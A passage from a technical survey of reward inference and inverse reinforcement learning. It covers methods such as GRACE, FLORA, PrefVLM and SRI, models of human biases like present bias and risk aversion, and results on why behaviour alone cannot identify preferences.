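GRACE has an optional data-cleaning step for poor demonstrations. The language model reads a trajectory and lists the states in which the agent has reached the goal, or reports that there are none. GRACE treats only these states as expert states and adds the rest of the demonstration to the negative examples. This removes aimless wandering and failed attempts from the expert data. It could also correct the driver's habit, because the model would probably mark only the arrival as the goal. The program would then reward arrival by either road, and a learner that values earlier rewards more would take the tunnel.

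But the same step would discard a real preference for the view from the bridge. It can't distinguish a bad habit from a preference about how to reach the goal, and it can only choose among states the demonstrator visited. If someone always leaves the mug too close to the edge of the shelf, the model may mark those states as the goal. The experiments don't show how well cleaning works on poor demonstrations, since the BabyAI demonstrations were optimal and the phone users all completed their tasks.

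### Five demonstrations on a real robot

GRACE's programs read object types, joint positions or the text of a phone's screen, but a kitchen robot has only camera images. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLORA, which learns reward programs from five video demonstrations. FLORA tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions, and a program turns their relative positions into a progress score. A language model writes the program's structure, and a separate optimiser sets its thresholds and weights.

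FLORA scores each program on three measures: how often its estimate of the task's current stage matches labels from GPT-4.1, how consistently its progress score rises over time, and how often the resulting reward is at least zero. Like TimeRewarder, it therefore counts a demonstrator's detours as progress.

The robot receives 1 point when a classifier detects success, plus a shaping term based on changes in the progress score, so success is defined by the classifier rather than the demonstrations. With shaping alone, a robot that lifts an object and then drops it would get about the same return as one that never picked it up, so FLORA also gives shaped bonuses for the highest milestone reached. Neither addition changes the optimal policy, so errors in the program can slow learning but can't change the goal.

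After 20 minutes of training with FLORA's reward, a physical arm succeeded in all 20 attempts to open a box and all 20 to insert a peg. With ReWiND, a neural reward model also trained on the demonstrations, it opened the box 8 times and inserted the peg 5 times, and with the success signal alone it never did either. After an hour with FLORA's reward, the arm unscrewed a light bulb and put it down in 9 of 20 attempts, but it never succeeded with either of the other two rewards. Xu and colleagues then reused the box program, unchanged, to train policies for two unfamiliar boxes. After 30 minutes, these policies succeeded in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts, compared with none for ReWiND.

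The program form itself seems to help. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network, using the same data and objective, its scores followed the course of new successful attempts slightly better (a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97). But it was worse at ranking a mixture of successful, partly successful and random attempts (0.60 against 0.80). The network was trained only on successes, and it was freer than the program to learn the passage of time instead of the task. Mistakes in GPT-4.1's labels also made the rankings worse. When objects started in unfamiliar positions, using human labels instead raised the correlation for ranking attempts from 0.57 to 0.68.

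### Comparisons by vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can judge which of two attempts better fits a description such as "open the door". *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several such models on 100 pairs of images per task. The most reliable, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right more than 70% of the time on every task, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but machine comparisons are still noisy.

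One response is to limit how much each wrong label can influence the reward. If a reward network gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.001, the usual loss of −log P is 6.9. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) discusses an alternative, the mean absolute error, which would be about 1 here and can never be much larger.

Another response is to ask people about the doubtful cases. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, used a small model that scores how well an image matches a description. Their method, PrefVLM, adds up the scores over two snippets and labels the one with the higher total as better. It then checks how likely the reward network considers that label:

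- If the network largely agrees with the label, PrefVLM keeps it.
- If the network gives the label a probability below 0.1%, PrefVLM reverses it.
- If the probability lies in between, the label counts as uncertain, and a person may get to answer instead.

The human labels train the reward network and also adjust the vision-language model. In five simulated manipulation tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels did as well as PEBBLE, a standard method that learns from human comparisons, did with 2,000. Machine labels alone led to almost no success, even after filtering. After adapting to one task, PrefVLM needed only 500 human labels for a related one.

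PrefVLM sends people the cases where the vision-language model and the reward network disagree, so it can miss mistakes that both models make. If someone wants the robot to open a door gently but the description only says "open the door", the vision-language model may rank yanking the door open above opening it gently. If the reward network has learned the same ranking, PrefVLM keeps the label without having a person check it.

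*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to eight tasks with a successor called ROVED. ROVED needed 50% to 80% fewer labels than PEBBLE from an "oracle", which can be a person or a larger model. PEBBLE received up to 30,000 oracle labels per run, so a script probably gave most of the "human" answers. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED halved the number of queries. Each Gemini query took about five seconds, while ROVED's small model answers in less than a hundredth of a second.

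### Ranking several images at once

People find it hard to rank many similar attempts, but a vision-language model can rank several images in one call. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot. They fitted rewards to the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats ranking as repeatedly choosing the best of the remaining images. If three images have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the first choice is correct with probability 0.67 and the second with probability 0.73, so the probability of the correct ranking is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

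The table gives average success rates over five runs. The ranking methods and the single-call pairwise method each made four calls per round of training. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, uses two calls for each pair, one to analyse the images and one to choose between them. The oracle doesn't depend on the model's judgements.

| Method | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
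| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Pairs, one call each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings of every length beat both pairwise methods at closing the door, though rankings of three did so by only one percentage point. Only rankings of four beat both at pressing the button, and none did at opening the drawer. The results varied widely between runs. Splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model worked about as well as Plackett–Luce. The largest difference was for rankings of five on the button task (26% against 7%), but it was not significant after Katkuri and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.405).

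Rankings might still save calls. With one list of three per round, training took 182 calls, compared with 728 for single-call pairs and 1,456 for RL-VLM-F. But the average success rate at opening the drawer fell to 49%, and one of the five runs failed completely.

Katkuri and colleagues had to try several camera positions because the models were sensitive to small changes in the view. They also made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't hide the object, and chose tasks where success was easy to see. Even so, all the methods that relied on the model's judgements fell far short of the oracle on the door-closing and button-pressing tasks. Four lists of five images imply 40 comparisons, ten times as many as four pairs. But if the model consistently misjudges a certain view, the extra comparisons repeat the mistake.

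## How can a demonstrator's mistakes be built into the inference?

Most of the methods so far allow for mistakes with the Boltzmann model, which describes slips that have no pattern and are rarer the worse they are. At β = 1, a person picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if it is worse by 1, and 5% of the time if it is worse by 3. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), an online textbook, suggests that this kind of noise suits tasks such as throwing a ball. It doesn't suit a man who smokes every day, knows the risks and keeps trying to quit, because his lapses are easy to predict and he may be careful about everything else.

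No value of β fits the smoker, because the Boltzmann model always makes the better of two options at least as likely as the worse one. If he smokes on nine occasions out of ten, a learner that uses this model infers that he prefers smoking, and more data of this kind only strengthens this inference. The remedy is to use a choice rule that reproduces the person's mistakes, and then infer the reward with Bayes' rule as before.

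### Present bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes giving in to temptation in its model of the demonstrator. The model uses hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the strength of the bias. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more now than $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23), so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30.

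Discounting by γ^d can't produce this reversal, because each day of delay shrinks the value by the same factor. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) cites as further evidence of this inconsistency that some people pay a personal trainer to force them out of bed at 6 am. They would have no reason to do so if they always followed their own plans.

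Suppose someone sets out for a café five minutes from home. One doughnut shop is two minutes from home in the other direction, and an identical one is three minutes from home on the way to the café. The person walks towards the café but stops at the doughnut shop on the way. A doughnut is worth 1, a meal at the café is worth c, k is 1, and each time step is one minute.

| Decision | Value of a doughnut | Value of the café | What the choice implies |
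|---|---|---|---|
| At home, heads for the café | 1/3 (nearer shop) | c/6 | c > 2 |
| At the shop on the way, stops | 1 | c/3 | c < 3 |

The present-biased model infers that the café meal is worth between two and three doughnuts. It can correctly rank the meal above the doughnut without the exact value of k, because the bias can explain this trip only if k is above ¼, and for every such k the meal is worth more than 1.5 doughnuts.

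A rational model infers the opposite, because someone who preferred the café would have kept walking. It also has trouble explaining the rest of the trip, since a rational doughnut lover had no reason to pass up the nearer shop. If walking carries no penalty, the best fit under the Boltzmann model assigns almost no value to the café meal, and even then it gives the person only a 50% chance of choosing the shop on the way. A robot that uses the rational model will bring back a doughnut if the person later sends it out for lunch.

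Evans and colleagues call this person naive for not foreseeing the temptation. A "sophisticated" person knows they would stop at the shop and may take a longer route to avoid it. If that route takes seven minutes, choosing it over the nearer doughnut shop implies that c is above 2.67. It also implies that c is below 3, because otherwise the person could have walked past the doughnuts without stopping.

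In one of their tests, a fictional character bought doughnuts on two trips out of three and took a detour to the café on the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, while a model without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% inferred a preference for the café. This is weak support for the model, because 54% is barely a majority and a fictional character has no true reward to check against.

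The learner can infer from the trips whether the person foresees their own lapses, but the designer has to choose the shape of the discount curve and a range for k. The designer also has to decide that the undiscounted value is what the person really wants. The learner can't infer that from the trips, because someone could argue that wanting a doughnut now is as real a preference as having wanted the café earlier.

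### False beliefs

Perhaps the person didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop. Then a rational doughnut lover would have made the same trip, and c is below 1. Present bias and a false belief therefore both explain the trip, but they imply opposite preferences.

Evans and colleagues add beliefs to the choice rule by averaging the value of each action over the states the person thinks possible:

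value of action a = Σ p(s) × (value of a in state s), summing over every state s

Here p(s) is the probability the person assigns to state s, and they update it by Bayes' rule as they see more. For example, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a shop is open counts a doughnut there as 0.2 of a doughnut. The learner infers these probabilities together with the reward, k and the amount of noise.

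Background knowledge can help people choose between the explanations. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that a character knew the area, and showed them earlier trips on which the character had gone to the café. These participants rated temptation the most plausible reason for stopping at the doughnut shop. Participants without this background explained the trip by false beliefs or a preference for one shop more often than by temptation.

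The designer has to list the facts a person might be wrong about and know what the person could see along the way. The calculation also has to check every combination of beliefs, rewards and biases on a grid, which is practical only in small worlds.

### Wrong beliefs about how actions work

People can also be wrong about what their actions do, like a driver who brakes too late on ice. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model this with the usual rule,

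P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

but Q(s, a) is the return that the person would expect if the world worked as they believe it does. Suppose a driver always takes the bridge, believing that it takes 10 minutes and the tunnel 15, when the tunnel really takes 8. A learner that uses the real times infers that the driver likes bridges. A learner that uses the believed times can infer that the driver wants to save time, so it takes the tunnel.

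The learner isn't given the believed times. Reddy and colleagues estimate such beliefs from tasks whose reward is already known, then hold them fixed while inferring rewards for new tasks. A single known task isn't enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did.

In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the reward of a demonstrator with wrong beliefs, while the two-stage method learned it accurately. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

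Reddy and colleagues also tested the estimated beliefs with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then replaced each of their actions with one that would have the effect they seemed to expect. With this help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

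This shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but the learner knew the goal when it estimated them, so the study didn't test reward inference with people. Slow reactions could also look like a belief that the game is slow. The method needs the real dynamics, several tasks with known rewards, and a person whose beliefs don't change with practice.

### Aversion to risk

Suppose one road always takes 12 minutes, and another takes 10 minutes on nine days out of ten and 20 minutes on the tenth, for an average of 11. A driver takes the 12-minute road. A learner that assumes people care only about average travel time concludes that something else about this road is worth an extra minute to the driver. But the driver may just give more weight to the bad days.

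*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) replaced the average with a measure of risk. One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.2, half of the worst fifth of trips on the variable road take 20 minutes and half take 10, so the average is 15 minutes. The steady road is then better even for a driver who cares only about time.

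In the general version, the person considers a set of possible probability distributions and judges each option by its highest expected cost under any of them. This also explains why people avoid unknown odds. Most people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. No single guess about the mixture explains why they prefer the known urn for both colours. But if a person thinks anything from 30% to 70% red is possible, the worst chance of winning with the unknown urn is 30% for either colour.

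The learner starts with every possible distribution, and each demonstration rules some out, much as each comparison rules out some reward weights. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) is an extended version of this work. In its experiment, ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. From about a minute of driving by each person, the method reproduced styles that ranged from very cautious to risk-neutral. It predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. As with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, better predictions don't prove that the inferred reward is right.

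The method assumes that the driver knows how the car moves and what the other car might do, but not how likely each manoeuvre is. The designer therefore has to list the possible manoeuvres, as well as the features that make up the cost. If the cost weights are also unknown, the method can only approximately separate them from the driver's attitude to risk. The designer must also decide whether the robot should copy that attitude, because caution isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who carries hot soup slowly may want a robot to carry it slowly too.

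### Near-duplicate options

The Boltzmann model can make wrong predictions even when a person chooses sensibly, because it treats very similar options as separate choices. Suppose one path leads left around an obstacle, three almost identical paths lead right, and all four are equally good. The model gives each path a probability of ¼, but someone who thinks of the choice as left or right would go left half the time.

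Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories, including itself:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(return) / total similarity

If the three paths on the right count as identical, each has its weight divided by 3, and the probability of the left path returns to ½.

In an online test of this, 47.5% of people went left when there was one good path on each side. When a separate group of 37 people had three good paths on the right, 41% went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction, though 37 people are too few to show that LESS is exactly right.

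The miscount also makes a robot that uses the Boltzmann model learn too little from a demonstration that has many near-duplicates, and too much from an unusual one. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm that was carrying a coffee mug. A computer can't consider every path the arm could have taken, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. When the task was to avoid a laptop, rewards inferred from single demonstrations varied less from sample to sample with LESS than with the Boltzmann model, as long as the samples had no more than 100 paths.

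When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, however, the Boltzmann model gave the more consistent rewards. They suggest that a few unusual demonstrations dominated the result each time, which would make it consistent but not necessarily correct. LESS also needs the designer to choose which features determine how similar two paths are. These may include features that don't affect the reward, such as the side on which a path passes an obstacle.

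### Biases that help the learner

The doughnut example shows how a person's bias can make them easier to understand if the learner knows about it. The table shows where three people who value the café meal differently would each go if they chose rationally and if they were naive and present-biased with k = 1.

| Value of the café meal, in doughnuts | Rational person goes to | Present-biased person goes to |
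|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Café | Nearer doughnut shop |
| 2.5 | Café | Doughnut shop on the way |
| 4 | Café | Café |

Rational people all go to the café, so a learner can't tell the three values apart. If the people are present-biased and the learner knows it, one trip is enough to identify the right value. But a learner that wrongly assumes they are rational will conclude that two of the three prefer doughnuts.

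Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this effect systematically. They used simulated people, because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or check a real person's true reward. A rational planner works out the value V of each state from the rule

V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′) × (r + γV(s′))

where the sum covers each possible next state s′ and r is the reward for moving there. Chan and colleagues produced eight kinds of irrational planner by changing one part of this rule at a time.

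| Kind of planner | Change to the rule |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Replaces the maximum with an average that favours better actions |
| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales |
| Optimism or pessimism | Makes good or bad outcomes seem more likely |
| Prospect bias | Shrinks large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal | Counts the best moment instead of the total |
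| Myopic discount | Lowers γ |
| Myopic value iteration | Plans only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future less |

They generated 20 small random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. A learner that was given the exact bias observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the probability of each reward. For every bias except prospect bias, some strength of the bias led to more accurate inference than perfect rationality did (p < 0.001). Fairly strong optimism gave the most accurate inference. The second best was an "illusion of control" with n = 0.1, which is the reverse of that illusion because such a planner plans as if its actions hardly affect which of the possible outcomes occurs.

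Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse. Inference works better when the demonstrator's behaviour varies more with the reward. In a grid world with a hole in the ice, a rational planner near the hole moves away from it whatever the rewards are. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner where that reward is. Chan and colleagues measured this dependence by the mutual information between reward and behaviour, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They proved that in some tasks rational behaviour provides no information about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely.

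In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the learner gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information about the reward. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the learner gained 0.70 units, because a driver who cared enough about speed overtook by going off the road. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally when they teach robots, but mistakes like driving off the road are dangerous, so this teaching would often have to happen in a simulator.

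A learner that assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 did far worse when the person had one of the other biases, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often beat the Boltzmann learner, as did one that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. But to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, the learner needs a precise model of the bias. Each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once.

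### Demonstrators limited by their controls

A person can know how to do a task and still demonstrate it badly because of the equipment. Some joysticks move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so even an expert's movements are slow and jerky. If the designer knows the joystick's limits, the learner's model of the person can include only the movements the joystick allows. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works without this knowledge. It ignores the person's actions and learns only how close each state is to the goal.

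A neural network learns to give a score of δⁿ to a demonstrated state n steps from the end, where δ is between 0 and 1. The robot's reward for each step is the increase in this score. An earlier version of this idea trained the network to give every state outside the demonstrations a score of zero, which discouraged the robot from leaving the demonstrated path.

Li and colleagues instead fill in scores for the new states the robot reaches in its own attempts. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the robot leaves the demonstrated path ten steps from the goal, then rejoins it two steps from the goal after taking only four steps. The method treats the three new states as eight, six and four steps from the goal, so the scores along the shortcut are 0.35, 0.43, 0.53, 0.66 and 0.81. The score rises by the same total as on the demonstrated path, but the robot collects the increases sooner, so it prefers the shortcut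 if it discounts later rewards.

This works only if the scores at both ends of the shortcut are reliable. To check a state's score, the method runs the network several times with random parts switched off. It accepts the score if the results vary no more than they do for demonstrated states.

In a small grid world, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, while the robot could also move diagonally. Of the methods tested, only this one found the diagonal shortcut. In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration, the robot always reached the goal, taking 100 steps on average, compared with 113 for the earlier version. GAIL reached the goal 69% of the time and behavioural cloning 12%.

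Li and colleagues then collected joystick demonstrations of picking up an object, trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical arm. The cloned policy took 100 seconds and theirs took 12, which is about eight times faster, although they describe it as ten times.

The method needs a task with a clear final state, a demonstrator who reaches the right one, and a designer who is sure that faster is better. It can't distinguish someone who moved slowly because of the joystick from someone who moved slowly because the cup was full. Li and colleagues also mention that designers sometimes limit the controls for safety, and a robot that learns to exceed those limits may remove the precaution.

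## Can the mistakes be learned, and what if the model of them is wrong?

The doughnut example worked because the designer had thought of present bias. People have more biases than any designer can list, so ideally a learner would infer both the reward and the mistakes from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both.

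They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Suppose a driver always takes a bridge, which takes 10 minutes, when a tunnel would take 8. Many pairs produce this behaviour, including these four:

| Planner | Reward | A robot that maximises this reward takes |
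|---|---|---|
| Picks the best road | Bridges are good | The bridge |
| Picks the worst road | Bridges are bad | The tunnel |
| Takes the bridge, whatever the reward | Nothing matters | Either |
| Picks the best road, but with the wrong travel times | Saving time is good | The tunnel |

Every possible reward fits the driver's behaviour, because a planner that ignores the reward can be paired with any of them. Watching the driver in more environments can resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping, but it doesn't help here, since a planner can encode whatever the driver does in each one. Asking the driver questions doesn't help either, because answering is also behaviour, and someone who always picks the worst road might also always give the worst answer.

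### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for any pair that fits is also, with a short addition, a program for the policy.
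2. A few extra lines turn the policy back into a pair. One such pair is a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward, plus a reward of zero. Another is a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, plus a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. These trivial pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

A pair that matches our judgement of the person needs more information, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this information adds 20 bits to the program, and each bit halves a pair's prior probability, the sensible pair starts out about a million times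 less likely than a trivial one. More data can't change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

Favouring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the program.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, points out that theories with identical predictions are interchangeable if the aim is only to predict what people do. But a robot that acts on the reward would help the driver under one theory and work against the driver under another.

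### How far the result reaches

The proof shows that trivial pairs are nearly as simple as possible and that a reward is about as simple as its opposite. It assumes a programming language in which the extra lines are short, since someone could invent a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single character. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and that nobody has found a simple formula for them despite thousands of years of trying.

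The theorem also doesn't rule out inferring preferences using assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong. Their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they define what counts as a mistake. The Boltzmann model includes one, that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

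Evidence from inside the decision-maker might help too. Suppose Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. If Alice were a program, her code could show which calculation she made, provided that variables with names like "probability of winning" represent what their names suggest. In a brain, someone would first have to work out what the equivalent of each variable represents.

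The choice of planner matters even more when a machine can influence the person. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes people buy a product. Two learners can fit the same sales figures with different assumptions. One that assumes people are always rational will conclude that they wanted the product, while one that assumes they are rational only when nobody manipulates them will treat the purchase as a mistake.

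### Learning the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few assumptions are enough to learn the planner in practice. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network's structure resembles value iteration, a standard way to calculate optimal policies, but training can change the calculation to reproduce a bias.

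They tried two ways to avoid the impossibility result. The first trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in tasks with known rewards, then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward for each new task until the predicted behaviour matches the person's. The second needs no known rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

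The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators in random grid worlds. Six chose consistently: one planned perfectly, two had present bias, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise. Each method received 8,000 policies, and the method that uses known rewards also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the highest possible reward that a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of demonstrators.

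| Planner used for inference | Consistent demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes the Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect choices | 96% | 48% | 72% |

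For consistent demonstrators, learning the planner was on average no better than wrongly assuming that they chose perfectly. Shah and colleagues suggest that these demonstrators usually reached the best square, and knowing that square was enough to do well. The main benefit of learning the planner was not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. The clearest evidence that the network had learned a bias came from the noisy demonstrators with present bias. With known rewards, acting on the inferred rewards earned about 99% of the possible reward, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann model.

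Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The table supports this only for consistent demonstrators, where the exact calculation reached 96%. With noisy demonstrators, the exact calculation did much worse than the learned networks.

The experiment also illustrated the impossibility result. When the network started from random settings instead of near-optimal planning, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 3% of the possible reward. Yet this version predicted behaviour better: when the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near-optimal.

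All the demonstrators were simulated, and each used one planner throughout. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### From behaviour straight to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner. Their method, SRI, trains on a collection of tasks, each with recordings of people's behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One neural network condenses the recordings into a short summary, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of a state. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions. The labelled states don't have to appear in the recordings, so they can include states that only the robot will visit.

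For example, suppose that 70% of the people in the training data who take the bridge wrongly think it is faster, and 30% like the view. The tunnel is worth 1 and the bridge 0 to people who want to save time, and these values are reversed for people who like the view. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, which is 0.7 for the tunnel and 0.3 for the bridge. A robot that uses these rewards takes the tunnel, which is the best choice if nothing else is known about the driver. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data, their method makes the best possible use of the behaviour in this sense.

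The proof requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training data. In a town with a better view, most people who take the bridge may like it, but the trained network would still recommend the tunnel. The normative assumption is now in the labels. Someone has to know what the people in the recordings wanted, for instance because the experimenters gave them the task.

One advantage is that the behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task. Someone who points at a cup isn't trying to pick it up, so most planners would be of little use for interpreting the gesture, but a network can learn what people usually want when they point.

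SRI came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' grid worlds. In Meta-World, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. Picking up and placing an object was harder, because learning a policy for that task requires an exceptionally accurate reward. SRI also performed well with limited data, except on this task.

### How much a wrong model costs

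Without labelled data, a designer has to assume some model of the person's mistakes, and the model will be at least slightly wrong. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to present bias instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

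Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which wrong models still give the right answer. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary, a wrong model almost always produces a wrong reward. Given enough data, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can still find the optimal policies, but only if the person takes optimal actions most often.

A single choice shows why. With plenty of data, the Boltzmann model gives each option a return equal to the logarithm of the fraction of the time the person picks it, plus a constant. Suppose three roads have true returns of 3, 2 and 0, and a driver takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. With the constant set to zero, the fitted returns are −0.5, −2.3 and −1.2. The best road still has the highest fitted return, so a robot will choose it. But if that road closes, the robot will pick the worst of the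 three. The smoker who lapses nine times out of ten doesn't meet the condition.

This doesn't tell us how large the error is when the model is only slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, gave a limit for a reward with adjustable parameters, such as feature weights:

average squared error in the parameters ≤ 2D/c

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions under the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. It is zero if the model is exactly right. The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values.

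Fitting the reward minimises the usual loss, the average of −log P over the observed choices. With plenty of data, this loss can't go below a floor set by the person's own randomness. At the true reward, the loss is D above the floor, so the best-fitting reward can improve on it by at most D. Moving a distance e away from the best fit raises the loss by at least ce²/2, so the true reward is at most √(2D/c) from the best fit. This argument needs a lower limit on c only for the learner's model, which a designer can check, although Hong and colleagues assume one for the person as well.

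The value of c can matter more than the size of the modelling error. Suppose a fast stretch has a true weight of 2.2, and a driver chooses between two routes that differ only in how much fast road they have.

| Difference in fast stretches | Model's prediction for the faster route | How often the driver takes it | D | c | Inferred weight | Error | Largest error the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
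| 1 | 90% | 85% | 0.012 | 0.09 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 50% | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In both cases the model is wrong by five percentage points. The learner still gets a reasonable weight when the routes differ by a whole stretch, but concludes that the driver doesn't care about speed when they are nearly the same. Choices between similar options carry little information about the reward, so a small modelling error can hide that information.

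If c is zero, there is no limit on the error. This happens whenever the reward is ambiguous, as in the petrol station example, where two very different sets of weights predicted the same choices among three routes. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only one reward fits best. Their condition can also fail in less obvious ways. In a small grid world, moving up is the best action if a prize is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not for values in between, so the same behaviour fits two separate ranges of rewards.

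Hong and colleagues also proved a pessimistic result for continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as we like, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. In one of their examples, people pick a number between 0 and 1, and those with a low value of a parameter θ generally prefer low numbers. However, these low-θ people are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they do this only about six times in 10,000, so the model describes them well. But if the only recorded choice falls in that interval, the learner infers a high θ when the true one is low.

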